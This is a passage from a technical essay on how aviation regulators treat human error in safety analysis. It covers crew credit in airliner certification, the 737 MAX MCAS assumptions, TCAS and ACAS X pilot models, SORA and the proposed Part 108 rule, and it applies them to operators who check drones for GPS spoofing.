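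The history of the smaller figure is in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on meeting these limits. In the 1960s, British officials working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They attributed roughly a tenth of those to aircraft systems, and later assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions:

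$$\frac{10^{-6}\times0.1}{100}=10^{-9}.$$

So the hardware limits also began as round numbers, and the FAA does not present them as predictions of the accident rate.

The FAA describes quantitative assessments of the probabilities of crew errors as "not currently considered feasible". Instead, a manufacturer that relies on a crew action must verify that the aircraft gives the indication, that the crew will recognise it, and that there is a reasonable expectation they will complete the action in time. Engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists make this judgement, with simulator or flight tests in complex cases.

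If the action passes the review, the safety analysis assumes the pilot will perform it. The equivalent guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), AMC 25.1309, explicitly allows the analyst to set the probability of the corrective action to one. If the action fails the review, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

The analysis therefore does contain an error rate, and the rate is zero. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and causes a crash unless the crew responds correctly. With full credit for the crew, the fault never causes a crash. If crews get it wrong one time in a hundred, it causes one every ten million hours, a hundred times the limit for a catastrophe. To stay within the limit, they could fail at most

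$$\frac{10^{-9}}{10^{-5}}=10^{-4}$$

of the time. Showing that with 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 trials without an error, which may be why the FAA prefers expert judgement to a number.

The FAA does not let manufacturers use crew action as a substitute for sound design, and it requires them to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. They must also treat any set of failures as a single failure unless they can show that the failures are independent. This rule is stricter than THERP, which assumes only mild dependence by default. By the same standard, an operator and a program that both rely on an outdated map would count as one safeguard.

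These rules don't cover small drones, and they would be awkward to apply to a geolocation task because they don't naturally accommodate a check that works most of the time. With the Duke participants' hit rate, the hazard probability in the small mission was 0.022. An analysis that gave the operator full credit would put it at 0, and one that gave no credit would put it at 0.1.

### The pilots Boeing assumed

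The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much can depend on assuming that pilots will act correctly. Its MCAS function pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing at too steep an angle to the airflow, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both crashed, killing 346 people. The US accident investigators, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined the design process while the accident investigations were still under way. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, sets out what Boeing had assumed:

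- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to reduce the force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

These assumptions were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance. Based on them, Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major instead of catastrophic. On the scale above, that classification allowed a failure rate 10,000 times higher and allowed a single failure to cause the activation. The assumptions about pilots therefore determined how reliable the hardware had to be.

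Boeing tested pilots in a simulator on an easier problem than the crews faced on the real flights. It moved the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS controls, as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor fault behind the movement, so the pilots had only one problem to recognise. On the real flights, the same fault also set off the stick shaker (a stall warning that vibrates the control column) and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which of these warnings mattered most. A hit rate measured with a single clear alert has the same weakness when an operator on a real mission gets four alerts at once.

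On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew had the same fault and landed safely. The captain switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for good. Investigators looked at these three flights because of the crashes, so two in three isn't an error rate. But if crews failed only once in 10,000 such faults, two crashes would normally mean about 20,000 faults, in an aircraft type that had been in service for less than two years.

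### What has changed since 2019

Among its seven recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing and other manufacturers reconsider their assumptions about pilots, taking into account all the alerts that a fault could cause. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for validating such assumptions, and then to write those methods into its rules. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had reported that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought that more rigorous methods probably existed by 2019.

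The FAA's 2024 guidance, which replaced a 1988 version, emphasises that manufacturers should document failure modes and pilots' response times to them. This emphasis carries out an instruction in the certification reform law that Congress passed in 2020. The guidance also warns that the number of simultaneous failure conditions may affect how well a crew performs.

EASA has also proposed a memorandum on how crews recognise and diagnose failures, which FlightGlobal describes as an attempt to fill a gap in current guidance. GAMA, an association of aircraft manufacturers, sent regulators a method for predicting crew errors, *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024).

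The FAA has not accepted a probability of crew error. The reforms call for better evidence from manufacturers that the crew will act correctly, but once manufacturers supply it, the analysis still assumes the crew always will. Better evidence should expose assumptions as weak as those behind MCAS, but it does not help with a task that trained people get wrong one time in five, however clearly the display presents it.

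### Collision avoidance, where pilots have numbers

Most airliners carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS tells the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot flies the manoeuvre. Whether this prevents a collision depends on how quickly and firmly the pilot responds, so TCAS's designers needed a model of the pilot from the start.

The standard model assumes that the pilot reacts five seconds after the first instruction and changes the aircraft's vertical speed with an acceleration of a quarter of normal gravity. If TCAS then changes its instruction, the pilot reacts within two and a half seconds and pulls a little harder. For a pilot in level flight who reacts after $d$ seconds and accelerates at rate $a$ to a climb rate $v$, the height gained $t$ seconds after the instruction is

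$$v\left(t-d-\frac{v}{2a}\right).$$

A typical instruction is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. After 25 seconds, the standard pilot has gained about 460 feet, while a pilot who takes 12 seconds to react has gained about 285 feet.

Designers run such a pilot through large numbers of simulated encounters and compute a risk ratio:

$$R=\frac{\text{probability of a collision with the system}}{\text{probability of a collision without it}}.$$

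The simulations usually count near misses, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and a ratio above 1 means it increases the risk. The International Civil Aviation Organization's standard allows a ratio of at most 0.18 when the other aircraft has no such system, and 0.04 when it has one and its pilot responds.

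The operator's check in the small mission also has a risk ratio, which equals the miss rate, 0.2, because the probability of a false report cancels out. This cancellation makes risk ratios useful, because nobody has to know how often aircraft meet or attackers strike. The types of encounter still matter, since a pilot or an operator may do well in some and badly in others.

### How real pilots respond

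*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) reports radar data on how pilots near Boston responded to TCAS instructions to climb.

| Response to an instruction to climb | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| as the standard model assumes | 13% |
| right direction, but slower or gentler | 63% |
| opposite direction | 24% |

Some of the pilots in the last row may have seen the other aircraft and had good reason to ignore the instruction. But if 24 percent of pilots did nothing and everyone else responded perfectly, a ratio of 0.18 would already rise to

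$$0.24\times1+0.76\times0.18\approx0.38.$$

Manoeuvring the wrong way to avoid a collision can be worse than doing nothing. In 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had followed a TCAS instruction to descend. The other had also descended, following an air traffic controller's instruction instead of a TCAS instruction to climb.

The standard model therefore describes pilots poorly, but it is still useful as a fixed test. If two versions of TCAS are tested with the same simulated pilot in the same encounters, any difference between their ratios comes from the software. The comparison can still mislead, because a version that waits for better information before it alerts may do better than the other when pilots react in five seconds but worse when they take twelve.

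The developers of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, deal with this by modelling the pilot's response as random when they design the software. They describe an encounter as a Markov decision process in which the software chooses when to alert and what to advise. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer (2011) explain in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that software optimised for a pilot who always complies in the same way can become less safe when real pilots don't.

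A simple version gives the pilot a fixed chance of starting to respond in each second. With a chance of one in six, the average delay is five seconds, as in the standard model, but 16 percent of pilots still haven't responded after ten. These slower responses are a reason to design the software to alert earlier. The operator in the road-surveillance model has the same role for a piloting plan, but collision-avoidance researchers have records of real responses to compare with their assumptions.

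*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) also proves conditions under which an ACAS X instruction is certain to prevent a collision, provided that the pilot complies within given limits. It then compares the system's instructions with those conditions and reports cases where an instruction was not safe. Because the proof assumes that the pilot complies, it complements the risk ratio, which averages over pilots who comply and pilots who don't.

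### Remote pilots

A remote pilot sees traffic on a display rather than through a window, decides whether to turn, may have to ask a controller first, and then sends a command over a radio link. A model in which the pilot reacts to a spoken order in five seconds is wrong for this task, because the pilot also chooses the manoeuvre.

Guendel, Kuffner and Maki of MIT Lincoln Laboratory modelled how remote pilots manoeuvre to avoid other aircraft in *A Model of Unmanned Aircraft Pilot Detect and Avoid Maneuver Decisions* (2017). The model represents when the pilot acts, which way they turn and how far, with random variation based on simulator experiments with people. Engineers can use it to simulate far more encounters than volunteers could fly, and they did so to help develop US standards for the equipment that warns remote pilots of nearby aircraft.

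This is close to what a modeller of geolocation tasks would need, because it covers a person's judgement at a screen as well as their reaction time. But like the Duke hit rate, it comes from volunteers in an experiment with no adversary.

### SORA: human error as a list of objectives

Regulators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for many drone flights that are too risky for a simple permission but don't need full certification. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, wrote SORA, and EASA adopted the current version in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

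JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) starts with absolute safety targets. Drone flights should cause fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. In airspace where pilots mostly keep clear of each other by themselves, drone flights should cause fewer than one mid-air collision per ten million flight hours.

An applicant doesn't have to calculate either figure. They look up a ground risk class, based on the drone's size and speed and on how many people live below, and an air risk class. Together these give a level from I to VI, called the SAIL, which represents how much confidence the authority needs that the flight will stay under control. The SAIL then determines how robustly the applicant has to meet each of 17 safety objectives. Several of these concern people:

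| Objective | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crew trained and current | low | low | medium | medium | high | high |
| crew fit to operate | low | low | medium | medium | high | high |
| automatic protection from human errors | – | – | low | medium | high | high |
| safe recovery from human error | – | – | low | medium | medium | high |
| human-factors evaluation of the controls | – | low | low | medium | medium | high |

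(A dash means that the applicant need not show compliance.)

This process uses no error probabilities, and JARUS states that the SAIL "is not quantitative". A SORA applicant shows that the crew has training and that the drone limits the damage from a mistake, whereas nuclear regulators publish tables of human error probabilities. For a low level of robustness, a signed declaration is mostly enough. At that level, the UK CAA's *OSO 19*, its version of the objective on recovery from human error, requires systems that detect or correct such errors to follow industry best practice.

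SORA links its targets to its objectives through a maximum rate of losing control, which each SAIL is meant to achieve. Human error is one cause of losing control, but SORA doesn't specify how much of that rate it accounts for. JARUS describes the objectives as the collected experience of many experts. The objectives may well achieve the targets, but nobody could use them to find out whether an operator misses 5 percent of attacks or 50 percent.

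SORA does set numerical limits for one task that people often do, which is avoiding other aircraft. Its annex on this task sets maximum risk ratios of 0.66, 0.33 and 0.1 for airspace with low, medium and high risk of mid-air collision. The requirement covers the whole chain from detecting the other aircraft to deciding, commanding and carrying out the manoeuvre, so a slow or careless remote pilot makes it harder to meet. The Duke participants' miss rate of 0.22 would meet the medium-risk limit if the same scale applied to spoofing.

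But SORA is poorly suited to assessing spoofing. EASA excludes security from the scope of its version, and JARUS covers deliberate interference in a separate cyber supplement. One of SORA's calculations is also unreliable when there is an attacker. The applicant uses the average population density of the surrounding land to decide how securely a drone must stay inside its permitted area, because JARUS assumes that an escaped drone flies off in a random direction. If the average is 400 people per square kilometre and a town has 4,000 per square kilometre, an attacker who can steer the drone towards the town makes the risk to people ten times higher than calculated.

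### Part 108 and the people in charge of a fleet

The United States is preparing a rule, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The FAA published its proposal in August 2025. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version went to the White House's regulatory reviewers on 10 July 2026 and was still with them on 8 December, a day after Congress's deadline. The final requirements could therefore still differ from the proposed ones.

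The proposal replaces the traditional pilot in command with two roles, neither of which requires a pilot's certificate. An operations supervisor is responsible for the whole operation, including safety, compliance and, according to Autonomy Global (2025), adequate staff training. A flight coordinator oversees the flights. According to Unmanned Airspace, operators with larger or faster drones, or more of them, would need an operating certificate, a safety management system and a training programme.

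These requirements make someone responsible for the operator's performance but don't specify how good it must be. A company could meet them with flight coordinators who catch nearly every attack or with ones who catch half. Leaving the level unspecified is reasonable if the aircraft are safe without the coordinator's judgement, but not if the coordinator has to confirm a drone's position.

The proposal also relies on other pilots' eyesight. Crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones, except in places such as airports and the busiest airspace (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). A pilot can give way only to a drone they have noticed, and a small drone is hard to see from a moving cockpit. AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants all drones flown under the proposal to be able to detect and avoid aircraft, whether or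 not those aircraft broadcast. The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026.

### When a regulator will accept a number

| Setting | How the person enters the analysis | Main evidence | What the result is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| airliner systems | full credit after a review | expert judgement, simulator tests, service experience | an absolute limit per flight hour |
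| TCAS and ACAS X | a response delay and strength, sometimes random | simulations, radar records of real responses | comparing designs and meeting a risk ratio |
| SORA's safety objectives | training, fitness and protection from mistakes | declarations, tests, outside review | a permission, meant to achieve an absolute target |

Authorities accept a numerical model of a person most readily when it supports a relative claim, such as how much a system reduces risk compared with not having it. An error in the model then affects the estimated risk with the system but not the risk without it, and often affects competing designs in similar ways. When authorities need an absolute figure for a rare catastrophe, they leave the person's error rate out of the calculation and use a review or a set of requirements instead.

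The amount of data also matters. Every TCAS instruction leaves a record of the pilot's response, and the aircraft's tracks show whether it was correct. No comparable record exists for operators who check for spoofing, though planting test attacks could start to build one.

The FAA usually requires a manufacturer to assume that a condition the aircraft is designed to handle, such as bad weather, will occur with probability 1, unless the manufacturer has statistically valid data or service experience to support a lower figure. Applied to spoofing, this rule would mean assuming an attack on every flight until there is good data on how often attacks happen. This is equivalent to the worst-case attacker in the combined model.

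A regulator could therefore accept the Duke hit rate as evidence that a human check removes roughly 71 to 84 percent of the risk from large, flagged deviations. An absolute risk figure also depends on how often attacks happen and how often a missed attack kills someone. Suppose attacks happen once every 1,000 flight hours and operators miss 22 percent of them. To meet SORA's target of one death per million hours, no more than about one missed attack in 220 could kill someone, even if nothing else ever went wrong. The route, the drone's size and the limits on where it can fly would have to keep deaths that rare.
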